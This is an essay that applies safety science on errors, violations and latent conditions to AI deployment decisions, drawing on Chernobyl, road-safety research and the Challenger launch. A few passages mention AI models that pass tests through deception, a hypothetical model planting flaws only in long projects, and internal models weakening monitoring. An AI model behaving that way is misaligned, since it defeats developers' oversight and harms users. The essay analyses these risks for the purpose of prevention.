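# Errors and violations: what safety science says about how dangerous AI comes to be deployed

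## What counts as an error, a violation and a latent condition

Safety science studies how accidents happen in hazardous work, such as aviation or chemical processing, and how to prevent them. It draws a basic distinction between two kinds of human failure, errors and violations. An error is unintended: either an action did not go as planned, or the plan could not reach its goal. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure, usually without any wish to cause harm. Researchers look behind both for latent conditions, which are weaknesses that earlier decisions have built into an organization and that stay harmless until other failures combine with them. Much of this vocabulary comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who developed it from the 1980s onward, largely by studying disasters.

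The distinction also applies to the deployment of misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims, or use means, that their developers did not intend. If a company deploys a dangerously misaligned model, its staff may have failed to see the danger, or they may have seen it and gone ahead. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anyone will knowingly deploy plainly useless systems that also seek power in unintended ways. He worries more about systems that are useful and behave well in testing, either because they are deceptive or because they are aligned on the cases the testers tried. A developer who trusts such results has made an error. But Carlsmith also expects developers to differ in their incentives and sense of responsibility, so one could have doubts about a model and release it anyway.

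The type of failure determines which remedies are useful. Better tests help if a developer would have stopped on learning of the danger, but do little if the developer already knows. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends better design for slips, since training does not eliminate them, and training in good procedures for mistakes. For violations, it recommends practical rules, an explanation of the reasons for them and a higher chance of detection. All this assumes that errors and violations have different causes, which researchers have tested on drivers and offshore workers.

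### Slips, lapses and mistakes

*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) sorts errors by what the person intended. In a slip, the person carries out a good plan wrongly, and in a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, they act as planned but miss the goal because the plan was wrong. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who gives the usual dose to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need an adjusted dose, has made a mistake.

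Reason's scheme draws on three levels of performance that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described in 1983. At the skill level, people act smoothly and without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. At the rule level, they recognize a familiar situation and apply a procedure learned from experience or instruction. At the knowledge level, no rule fits, and people have to work out a plan from their understanding of how the system works. Rasmussen quotes operators from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who told Congress after the 1979 accident that they had been looking for the proper procedure when nobody had written one for what was happening.

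Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, and mistakes occur at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. A rule-based mistake can come from applying a good rule in the wrong situation. For example, a family doctor who sees a feverish child during an influenza epidemic might diagnose influenza and miss that the child has meningitis.

None of these categories depends on how much harm follows. Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to infer a monumental blunder from a fatal outcome, when the cause may have been an ordinary absent-minded slip. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is embarrassing, but the same kind of slip at a reactor's controls can help cause a catastrophe.

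### Four kinds of violation

A violation occurs when a person knowingly breaks a rule. Reason (2008) describes several kinds in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*. Routine violations are habitual shortcuts, like the tracks walkers make across a park when the planned paths take too long. These shortcuts spread where procedures are clumsy and where nobody punishes violations or rewards compliance. Optimizing violations serve a goal other than the job itself, as when a driver speeds for pleasure or a ship's officer passes too close to another vessel to show off.

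Situational violations occur when workplace conditions prevent people from doing the job, or doing it in the time given, without breaking a rule. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. But on some wagons the shackle was too short to reach until the impact squeezed the buffers, so the only immediate way to couple them was to stand between them. In British Rail's last years, shunters died between the buffers every year. Exceptional violations occur in rare circumstances, often emergencies. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* (Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2018) gives the example of a pharmacy that dispensed expired controlled drugs to a patient who urgently needed end-of-life care.

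According to Reason, situational violations build up because an organization responds to each accident by forbidding the actions that contributed to it. Each new prohibition narrows the range of permitted actions, but the work may still require as wide a range as before. Eventually workers can't do part of the job without breaking the rules. Workers who first break a rule because they must may then find the forbidden way easier and keep using it, which turns a situational violation into a routine one.

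Violations can be hard to sort into kinds. Jones and colleagues collected 31 violations from interviews with 24 pharmacy staff, sorted them independently and then had to discuss them to reach agreement. They classed 14 as routine, eight as situational, five as exceptional and four as optimizing. One of the "optimizing" cases doesn't fit well. An area manager told a pharmacist not to report a controlled drug supplied in error, because the report meant a lot of paperwork and the patient had come to no harm. The pharmacist felt very uncomfortable and gained nothing obvious by complying. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a later briefing note for the oil and gas industry, has a category that fits this case better: breaking a rule for the real or assumed benefit of the employer. That category is likely to matter more than thrill-seeking at a company with a product to launch.

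### Chernobyl, sorted twice

Reason became interested in violations because of the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. The operators were testing a generator that was supposed to power the cooling pumps for the two or three minutes between a loss of outside electricity and the start of the diesel generators. Reason sorts the human failures into mistakes by the people who planned the test, one serious slip by an operator who let the power fall too far, and deliberate departures from safe procedure in the last half hour, when the staff shut down one safety system after another to keep the test going.

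He calls those last acts mistaken circumventions, which he shortens to "misventions". In a misvention, someone deliberately breaks a good rule in the mistaken belief that doing so is safe, so the act is both a violation and a mistake. The operators knew they were departing from the procedures, but they apparently did not understand the reactor's physics well enough to foresee what would happen.

This sorting largely matches what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, when they blamed the accident almost entirely on the operating staff. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), written by an international advisory group, re-examined the evidence and revised much of that account.

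| What happened | Account of 1986 | Account of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Power fell to 30 megawatts | Operator error (Reason's slip) | Cause unknown, perhaps no operator error |
| Staff disconnected the emergency core cooling | Violation | The chief engineer had authorized it, as the rules allowed |
| The reactor ran below 700 megawatts | Violation | No rule forbade it at the time |
| Staff blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Violation | Procedures required this at low power |
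| Too little control-rod capacity remained in the core | Violation | Violation, but important for other reasons |

The last row is hard to classify. The rules required the capacity left in the core to be equivalent to at least 15 control rods. The computer that calculated this margin was about 50 meters from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes for each cycle. According to the IAEA group, the operator probably realized that the margin was shrinking but did not know its value during the critical part of the test. The staff also misunderstood the limit's purpose. With fewer rods in the core, any increase in steam there drove the reaction up more strongly, but the staff thought the limit helped them keep the power evenly spread. They broke the rule, but it is uncertain how far they did so knowingly, so the breach may have been partly an error.

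A better example of a deliberate departure remains after the revision. The test plan called for 700 megawatts. When the operators could not raise the power back to that level, they changed the plan on the spot and ran the test at 200 megawatts, without approval and with the reactor in a condition that nobody had analyzed. The advisory group criticized this more sharply than anything else the operators did. It fits the description of a mistaken circumvention well, since nothing suggests that the operators expected an explosion.

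Sixteen years after the revision, Reason's chapter still gave the older version. His categories do not depend on it, but the episode shows that they need to be applied with care. To call something a violation, an investigator has to establish what the rules were and what people knew when they acted, and the first official account of an accident may be wrong about both.

### Good rules, bad rules and no rules

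Reason argues that neither compliance nor violation is good or bad in itself. He divides situations into those with a good rule, those with a bad rule (one that is wrong for the circumstances) and those with no rule. He also considers whether the person found the act psychologically rewarding and whether there was any malice, which gives him 12 varieties of behavior. Breaking a good rule may be a satisfying bad habit, a mistaken circumvention or sabotage. When the rule is bad, following it may be what he calls mistaken compliance, and breaking it may be a correct violation.

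Mistaken compliance can kill, as it did after an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, on July 6, 1988. The emergency procedure sent everyone to the accommodation block near the top of the platform to await evacuation. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history* records that 81 people died there of smoke inhalation, waiting for instructions that never came while conditions visibly worsened. Reason attributes the deaths to a fireball. Some divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat by rope and ladder. The Loss Prevention Bulletin counts 61 survivors among the 226 people on board.

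Where no rule exists, people improvise, correctly or mistakenly. Reason is fairly forgiving of mistaken improvisations, because people solve new problems by trial and error and some mistakes are inevitable. Much depends on whether the situation gives them a chance to recover.

### Latent conditions and the Swiss cheese model

The operators at Chernobyl did not know about a flaw in the reactor's design. Its control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod was lowered from its highest position, the graphite first displaced water at the bottom of the core, which briefly sped up the reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore make matters worse, and the IAEA group thought it probably did on the night of the accident. Staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had identified the effect in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other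 plants and promised to change the design, but did not do so.

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, compares latent conditions to pathogens that live in the body without causing disease until something else goes wrong. Designers, managers and regulators create them, often years before an accident, and people in higher positions have more opportunity to do so. Reason cites an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes and attributed only about 8% of them to operators' initiating actions.

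The same article explains why organizations tend to settle conflicts between production and safety in favor of production. Spending on production has fairly certain results that managers learn of quickly, whereas spending on safety is meant to prevent accidents, which also depend partly on luck. Feedback on safety spending is therefore rare, and often misleading, until a terrible accident happens.

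Ten years later, *Human error* (Reason, 2000) gave the idea its best-known form. A hazardous system has several layers of defense, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and procedures. Each layer resembles a slice of Swiss cheese, except that its holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Some holes are active failures, the errors and violations of people in direct contact with the system, and these tend to be brief. Others are latent conditions, which can last for years and come from decisions that may have been sound when people made them. Latent conditions such as understaffing and time pressure also make active failures more likely.

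*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the picture stresses chance over deliberate action, so it suits some accidents better than others. In 1990, Reason worried that the pathogen comparison would be worthless if investigators could recognize latent failures only after an accident. By 2000 he was confident that organizations could find and repair them in advance. The Ignalina case shows that they can be found, since engineers there discovered the flaw three years before the Chernobyl accident, but it was not repaired in time.

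### How an AI developer decides on a release

Before deploying a new model, a company has its own staff test what it can do and how it behaves, sometimes with help from outside evaluators. How these pre-deployment evaluations affect the decision to deploy depends on the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that twelve companies had such a policy in December 2025.

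Most frameworks use capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as enabling a novice to make a known biological weapon, at which the company must strengthen its safeguards before continuing, or halt. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, evaluators ran trials to measure how much it helped novices and checked how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, without which a low score may understate what the model can do.

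Company executives normally make the final decision. Some take advice from an internal body, such as the OpenAI group that reviews and approves the company's descriptions of how its models could cause severe harm. All twelve policies provide for accountability in some way, which may involve a board or outside reviewers. Companies publish their frameworks, and they commonly publish some of their test results when they release a model. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a developer that departs from its own policy may be breaking the law.

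Reason's third possibility, the missing rule, could apply to the release of a misaligned model. Most of the frameworks in METR's comparison concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, though Google DeepMind's covers misalignment by name, and Naver's and xAI's cover loss of control. Under the other frameworks, a developer might release a badly misaligned model without crossing any defined threshold, which would be a mistaken improvisation rather than a violation.

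Public release is also a late point to start counting a model as deployed. Developers use new models heavily in their own work, to write code and run experiments, often before any customer has access. A misaligned model used this way could tamper with research, weaken the company's monitoring or help to train its successor badly. Heavy internal use is therefore a form of deployment, and a rule that requires tests only before public release does not cover it. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, partly closes this gap by requiring safeguards during development at its highest threshold, "Critical", whatever the plans for release.

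### One bad release, several explanations

Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes software. Its framework requires staff to test the final version for sabotage (flaws the model plants on purpose) and to hold the release if they find it in more than 1% of tasks. The company releases the model, and customers later discover planted flaws in 6% of tasks.

It could have been a slip. An engineer meant to test the final version but picked last week's from a list, and that version passed. An automatic check that the tested and released versions match would have caught this.

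It could instead have been a mistake. The staff tested the right version exactly as the framework required and found nothing, and everyone believed the result. But every test task took a few minutes, and the model sabotages only projects that last for days, so the company needed a better test.

A situational violation happens when working conditions make a rule hard to follow. For example, the full test might take nine days when the managers had allowed four. The staff would run what they could, see nothing alarming and sign the form, knowing that the framework called for more. Reminding them of the rule would not give them the other five days. They would need a faster test, or someone with the authority to postpone the launch.

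In a mistaken circumvention, the head of testing had time to run the test but skipped it because the model differed from its predecessor only by a little extra training, and the predecessor had passed. She knew the rule but was wrongly sure that it served no purpose in this case. The extra training had produced the sabotage. She might have run the test if she had known why the rule covered small changes, or if she had needed a colleague's consent to waive it.

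Customers would receive the same product each time, and outsiders could not tell which of these had happened without the company's internal records. One latent condition could also contribute to several of them. For example, if executives announce a launch date before testing begins, hurried engineers are more likely to pick the wrong version, and testers have a reason to prefer short tasks to long ones.

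In all four versions the people involved believe the model is safe enough. In a fifth, the company has a good test and the time to run it, and the executives read the result of six in a hundred. They launch on schedule anyway because a competitor is about to launch, which is a violation for the employer's benefit.

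## Drivers and offshore workers: do errors and violations have different causes and remedies?

Most of the evidence that errors and violations have different causes comes from questionnaires that ask people how often they commit each. Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990), in *Errors and violations on the roads*, asked 520 drivers 50 such questions. These covered both deliberate acts, such as speeding, and unintended failures, such as misjudging the speed of an oncoming car or trying to pull away from a traffic light in third gear. The list became the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which researchers have since adapted for motorcyclists, professional drivers and teenage cyclists.

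The team then looked for groups of answers that rose and fell together, and found three: violations, dangerous errors, and lapses that seldom hurt anyone. If a single trait such as carelessness lay behind all the answers, they would have formed one group. Reported violations declined with age, but reported errors did not. Men of all ages reported more violations than women, and women reported more lapses.

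Later studies have mostly kept the division between errors and violations, but the details vary. *Aberrant driving behaviour* (1995) repeated the study with 135 drivers in Western Australia and also found three groups, but they were general errors, dangerous errors and dangerous violations. Young drivers there reported both dangerous errors and violations more often, so the contrast in age may not hold everywhere.

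Comparisons with other tests are better evidence for different causes. *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (De Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015) reports several of these as correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. Among 101 drivers with an average age of 80, violations correlated .29 with thrill-seeking, and errors −.07. In another study, errors correlated about .35 with scores on tests of spotting hazards, and violations about .10. These results fit the idea that violations depend mostly on what drivers are willing to do, and errors on what they are able to do. But among 975 new drivers, those who reported more violations also tended to report more errors (a correlation of .52). This link may be real, or it may only reflect some people's tendency to choose higher ratings on questionnaires.

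### Are violations more dangerous?

Parker, Reason and colleagues surveyed more than 1,600 drivers for *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement* (1995). Drivers who reported more violations also had more accidents, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and exposure to traffic. Errors and lapses did not predict accidents. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues cite this result in *Bending The Rules* (1998), a conference paper on the oil industry, and call violations the most dangerous form of human failure.

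The gap narrowed as more data came in. De Winter and Dodou pooled the available studies in 2010, and again with Stanton in 2015. The table gives the correlations from the 2015 paper.

| Compared with | Violations | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that drivers reported (2010 analysis) | .13 | .10 |
| Accidents that drivers reported (2015 analysis) | .13 | .09 |
| Accidents that 975 new drivers reported, added up over four surveys | .24 | .19 |
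| Accidents in official or company records | .04 | −.03 |
| Recorded driving speed | .24 | −.08 |

The correlations in the first two rows are small and close together. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so violations account for less than 2% of the differences between drivers in reported accidents, and errors for about 1%. When de Winter and colleagues used both scores, along with age, sex and mileage, to predict accidents among the new drivers, violations were a much stronger predictor than errors. They advise caution about this result because the two scores overlap so much.

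Accidents are rare and depend partly on luck, so a weak correlation with them does not necessarily mean a weak effect. De Winter and colleagues simulated five million drivers who differed in their underlying risk. Under their assumptions, even a perfect measure of each driver's risk would correlate with accidents at only √(*m*/(*m* + 1)), where *m* is the average number of accidents per driver. That correlation is .58 when *m* is 0.5, which is typical of self-reports covering three years, and .37 when *m* is 0.16, which is typical of official records over the same period. Adding up accidents across several surveys raises *m*, which helps explain the higher figures in the third row.

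The low figures for recorded accidents are harder to dismiss. In the first three rows, both the violations and the accidents are reported by the drivers themselves. Frank drivers will admit to more of both than drivers who want to look good, so the two will correlate even if violations cause no accidents (shared-method bias). One of the errors drivers are asked about is hitting something while reversing, which is itself an accident.

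*The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor* (af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman, 2015), a reanalysis that included many unpublished results, found much larger effects in studies that relied on drivers' own reports of accidents than in studies that used records. It put the true correlation between violations and accidents below .07. De Winter and colleagues reply that recorded accidents are too rare to reveal much about what predicts them. In one of their samples, only 24 of 651 motorcyclists had a crash on record. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents* tested the questionnaire against both kinds of accident data in four groups of private and professional drivers, and found that it predicted only self-reported accidents, although the records contained more accidents on average.

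Shared-method bias cannot explain the last row of the table, because researchers measured the speeds with instruments, on the road or in simulators. Drivers who report more violations drive faster, while those who report more errors drive, if anything, slightly slower. This is good evidence that the two scores measure different things. The evidence that speeding is dangerous does not rely on the questionnaire either. The International Transport Forum's *Speed and Crash Risk* attributes 20 to 30% of fatal crashes to inappropriate speed.

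The questionnaire probably understates the role of errors, because people know when they are speeding but may never notice a hazard they missed. New drivers' accident risk drops steeply over their first few years as their skill improves, yet the errors they report stay about the same.

Research in airline cockpits also counts against ranking violations first. *Meeting Expectations* (Hudson, Vuijk and colleagues, 2008) describes work by the psychologist Robert Helmreich and his team on American flight decks. Deliberate non-compliance made up 54% of the failures they recorded, but only 2% of it was consequential. Procedural errors made up 29%, and 23% of those increased the risk to the flight. On these figures, consequential procedural errors outnumbered consequential violations by about six to one.

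Investigators of fatal accidents in the oil and gas industry, however, find non-compliance more often than anything else. Both findings make sense if violations do harm mainly by removing a margin of safety, so that nothing stops a later error from causing an accident. A crew that skips the test for flammable gas may come to no harm until somebody drops a hammer and strikes a spark. Free, who wrote a doctoral thesis on violations in British railway accidents, put this as an equation: violation plus error equals disaster. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask which is more dangerous, and reducing either should prevent accidents.

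### Why offshore workers broke the rules

A driver can nearly always obey a speed limit, so driving studies reveal little about rules that get in the way of a job. In the 1990s, psychologists from the universities of Leiden and Manchester studied such rules for Shell, questioning 182 operators and supervisors on North Sea installations. Four factors predicted who broke the rules: expecting to have to bend them to get the work done, feeling skilled enough to manage without the procedure, seeing opportunities for a shortcut or a better method, and having poorly planned work.

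According to *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, these four factors explained 64% of the variance in violating. A rival model, which assumed that people are bad and lazy and obey only if supervisors catch and punish them, explained 20%. The two sets of factors together explained 67%.

Variance measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. Suppose a researcher guesses each worker's violation score. Without information about individual workers, the best guess for everyone is the average. The researcher then guesses again, using each worker's answers about the four factors. If the squared errors of the new guesses add up to 36% of the earlier total, the factors explain 64% of the variance. This does not mean that the factors cause 64% of violations, or that fixing them would prevent that many.

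The shares for the two models add up to more than 67% because they overlap. Once the four factors are in the equation, supervision and punishment add only three percentage points, but if supervision and punishment had gone in first, the four factors would have added 47. Hudson and colleagues, who put the increase at five points rather than three, explain that planning and expectation already include much of what makes supervision effective. For example, if good supervision leads workers to expect that they can keep to the rules, its effect is counted under expectation.

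The study also found it much more informative to ask workers whether they expected to have to break rules than whether they intended to. Asking about intentions was useless because nearly all the workers meant well.

There are several reasons to be careful with these percentages. Reason's chapter says that the factors predict "actual violating behaviour", but *Meeting Expectations* calls the outcome reported non-compliance. It mentions evidence that the workers answered candidly but doesn't describe it. Because the workers supplied both the predictors and the outcome, shared-method bias could affect these percentages too. The problem may be even worse than in the driving studies, because expecting to break a rule is so close to having broken it. Someone who broke a rule last month will naturally expect to do it again, whatever the cause.

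The full analysis is in a 1996 Leiden University report for Shell. Neither Reason's chapter nor *Bending The Rules* includes the survey questions or mentions a test of the equation on a second group of workers. Such a test matters because an equation fitted to 182 people usually predicts less well for other people.

Hudson and colleagues themselves give the most important reason for caution. They write that supervision and the threat of punishment predicted little because Shell had already largely solved those problems. If every driver in a town passes the same speed camera each morning, the camera cannot explain why some speed more than others, however well it works. The study supports only the claim that, among workers who were already well supervised, those who expected to have to bend the rules reported bending them most. It does not establish Reason's general conclusion that focusing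 on detection, supervision and punishment brings only marginal improvements.

### What enforcement does on the roads

Road authorities can test enforcement more directly by changing the amount of it and counting crashes. Høye (2014), in *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps*, pooled 15 studies of speed cameras and found about 20% fewer crashes, with smaller effects farther from the camera. Systems that measure average speed over a stretch of road were associated with larger reductions, of 30% in all crashes and 56% in those that killed or seriously injured someone, though these figures come from only four studies.

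Part of a camera's apparent benefit can be luck, because authorities tend to install cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a more normal one anyway. Høye thinks this may have inflated one result, a 51% reduction in fatal crashes, but sees no sign of it in the others. Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, corrected for differences between places with and without cameras and still found 15% fewer collisions at English camera sites. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths*, a review of 35 studies, reports reductions near cameras ranging from 8% to 49%.

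Police checks for drunk driving have effects of a similar size. *The Effects of Drink-Driving Checkpoints on Crashes* (Erke, Goldenbeld and Vaa, 2009) estimates a 17% reduction in crashes, but says this is probably somewhat too high because of publication bias. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, reports a 22% reduction in Australia and 12% in the United States. It suggests that Australia does better because its police test about one driver in three each year and test everyone they stop. The European Commission (2021) expects that doubling speed enforcement in general would reduce accidents by about 20%.

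*Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* rates eleven reviews of enforcement as moderate quality at best. Enforcement can also increase some types of collision. In one of those reviews, cameras at traffic lights were associated with about 10% fewer right-angle collisions but 40% more rear-end collisions, presumably because drivers braked harder.

Harsher penalties seem to do less than a higher chance of getting caught. In Norway, Elvik and Christensen (2004) found that higher fines improved compliance with speed limits only where there were cameras, although seat-belt use rose with the fine. *Association between increase in fixed penalties and road safety outcomes* (2016) combines nine rather different studies of compliance. According to Goldenbeld's summary of its results in *Increasing traffic fines*, raising fines by up to 50% made no difference, and raising them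 by 50 to 100% was associated with 15% fewer violations. SWOV cites Israeli and American data in which each 1% increase in the penalty reduced red-light running by 0.2%.

Drivers who collect enough penalty points can lose their licenses, but the effect of this threat wears off. According to SWOV's *How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies found that crashes, deaths and injuries fell by 15 to 20% at first, but that the improvement had disappeared after a year and a half. SWOV expects the effect to be short-lived wherever the chance of detection is small.

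Travelwest's *Traffic-law enforcement & its relationship with risk of death from crashes* summarizes a study that followed more than 10 million people for over a decade. A conviction for a traffic offense reduced the risk of death in a crash by 35% over the following month.

### Why the two results differ

The road studies and the offshore survey conflict less than they first appear to, because the Leiden survey compared workers who had roughly the same supervision, while the camera studies looked at what happened when supervision changed.

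Some rules are also harder to follow than others. A driver can obey a speed limit by slowing down and arriving a few minutes later, but the British Rail shunters could not comply with their rule when using the short shackles, and testers cannot finish a nine-day test in four days. Reason argues that the main task is to make compliance more rewarding, through procedures that work and describe the quickest way to do the job. He puts less weight on stiffer penalties. If managers respond to an unworkable rule only by watching more closely, the work will probably slow down or the workers will hide what they do. According to *Meeting Expectations*, rule-breakers already tend to keep quiet, so their colleagues may rely on precautions that nobody has taken.

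Fines have little effect on drivers who weigh the odds because speeders are rarely caught. If one speeding trip in a thousand leads to a fine of $100, the expected cost of speeding is 10 cents a trip, and doubling the fine adds another 10 cents. At a camera that catches half of all speeders, the same doubling adds $50. This may be why higher fines in Norway reduced speeding only where there were cameras. But people don't always judge the odds correctly. SWOV mentions drunk drivers who had escaped detection for years and, once caught, wrongly believed that their chances of getting caught again had gone down.

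After two major accidents in spring 2004, managers at BP's Texas City oil refinery announced zero tolerance for willful rule-breaking and used punishment more to create a "culture of discipline". The refinery exploded in March 2005, which Hudson and colleagues take as a sign that the punishments had not worked. But the case is weak evidence against enforcement, because the policy had been in place for less than a year and many managers said in interviews that nobody had enforced the procedures consistently. Severe penalties without reliable detection do little to reduce violations on the roads either.

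### Which remedies researchers have tested

Regulators match remedies to types of failure much as the theory suggests. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives much the same advice as the HSE. It also recommends checklists and independent checks to reduce slips and lapses, drills for abnormal situations to reduce mistakes, and realistic workloads to reduce rule-breaking. It cites no trials of any of these measures.

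The road studies have thoroughly tested detection as a remedy for violations, and have tested penalties to some extent. There is much less evidence for making rules workable. The offshore survey suggests that workable rules matter, but it did not test whether rewriting a procedure leads fewer people to break it. The driving research supports remedies for errors only indirectly. New drivers have fewer accidents as they gain skill, but that comes from practice, and a training course may not have the same effect.

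Hudson and colleagues sort the remedies for violations into two groups. The first includes better procedures, well-planned work, coaching by supervisors, and discussions in which workers and managers agree on what to change. The second, which they consider less effective, includes training, stricter detection, choosing more compliant staff, and paying people to comply or punishing them if they don't. They warn that training can make workers feel competent enough to do without the procedure. Compliant staff will also follow bad procedures, and studies of the American nuclear industry found this to be a more common problem than ignoring good ones. The ranking rests largely on the offshore model, so it shares the weaknesses of that study.

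Detection finds only the people who are already breaking rules, and more cameras would not change that. In a separate offshore survey by Hudson and Verschuur, 34% of respondents, whom the researchers called wolves in sheep's clothing, had not broken rules recently but would have had no great problem doing so. *Bending the rules II*, a manual that Hudson, Lawton and colleagues wrote for Shell, therefore advises managers to look for the conditions that lead to violations even when nobody is committing any. *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, a review of the wider research, concludes that no single response works for every kind of rule-breaking, and that managers should find out why people break rules before choosing a response.

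Nearly all these remedies target the person who does the work. But according to *Meeting Expectations*, supervisors often know about violations and condone them to get the job done, and managers send conflicting messages about safety and production. In that paper, Hudson and colleagues propose consequences for line managers as well as workers. Road enforcement provides little evidence on whether this would help, because a speeding ticket normally goes to the driver, not to an employer who set an impossible delivery time.

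## The Challenger launch: gradual acceptance of risk or a calculated gamble

Drivers know when they are speeding, but it is much harder to establish what the people who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* knew. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The night before, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets had advised against launching in such cold weather, but managers overruled them. The usual explanation afterwards was that the managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. After studying NASA's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded instead that they sincerely believed the launch was safe enough, because years of flying with damaged booster seals had changed their idea of what was normal.

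### Damaged seals, 1977 to 1985

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters under contract to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was made of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to hold.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, traced the problem to a 1977 test in which the joint bent open under pressure, when the designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the bending mattered much, and the design stayed the same. By December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not work as a backup. They reclassified the joint as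 a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, and in March 1983 NASA waived its requirement for a backup.

Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings at all. These are some of the flights on which it did:

| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol made of it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A primary ring had eroded by 0.053 inches | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
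| February 1984 | Primary rings had eroded in two joints | Acceptable, since a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory and the calculated maximum was 0.090 |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Gas had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary ring had eroded too | A formal "launch constraint", which the booster manager then waived for every flight |
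| October 1985, at 75°F | Gas had passed primary rings | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight |

The safety margin in the second row is only about 5%, and the erosion in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. The staff attributed this to a ring that had been faulty from the start and a leak test before launch that had been too weak to reveal the fault, so they raised the test pressure for that kind of joint. But they also knew that higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from the gas. After an earlier increase in test pressure for the joints between segments, more than half of the missions had damage in those joints, compared with one of the first nine.

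Cold was a further problem. In tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985, engineers squeezed O-ring rubber between metal plates, then moved the plates apart, as happens in the joint at ignition. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned a vice president that failure in a joint between segments could cost lives. The company set up a task force, whose members soon complained that they could not get the help they needed. In August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that work on the seals should speed up but that it was safe to keep flying.

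### The conference call

On January 27, forecasters expected temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit at launch time. According to the Commission, Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns that evening in a conference call between Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly thought the cold would harden the rubber and make it seal the joint too slowly. He later compared this to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

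Someone pointed out that gas had also passed the rings at 75°F. Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern and said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, thought the data did not change the case for flying.

Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that evening it was trying to prove that they were not, and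 it "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

The officials who made the final launch decision heard nothing about this argument. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, testified that he had decided not to report it to the next level of management. At launch the joint was at about 31°F, and the seals in the right booster failed.

### The case for a gamble

The explanation most people accepted fits the picture of an amoral calculator, an actor that breaks safety rules whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) takes this picture from Robert Kagan and John Scholz (1984). They were writing about business firms and recognized other reasons for breaking the law, such as incompetence and misunderstanding of the law.

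NASA, though not a business, was under similar pressure. It had won Congress's support for the shuttle by promising that commercial satellite launches would pay for much of the program, so fewer flights meant less income. Thiokol's contract was worth an estimated $800 million, and Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that a competitor might win the contract.

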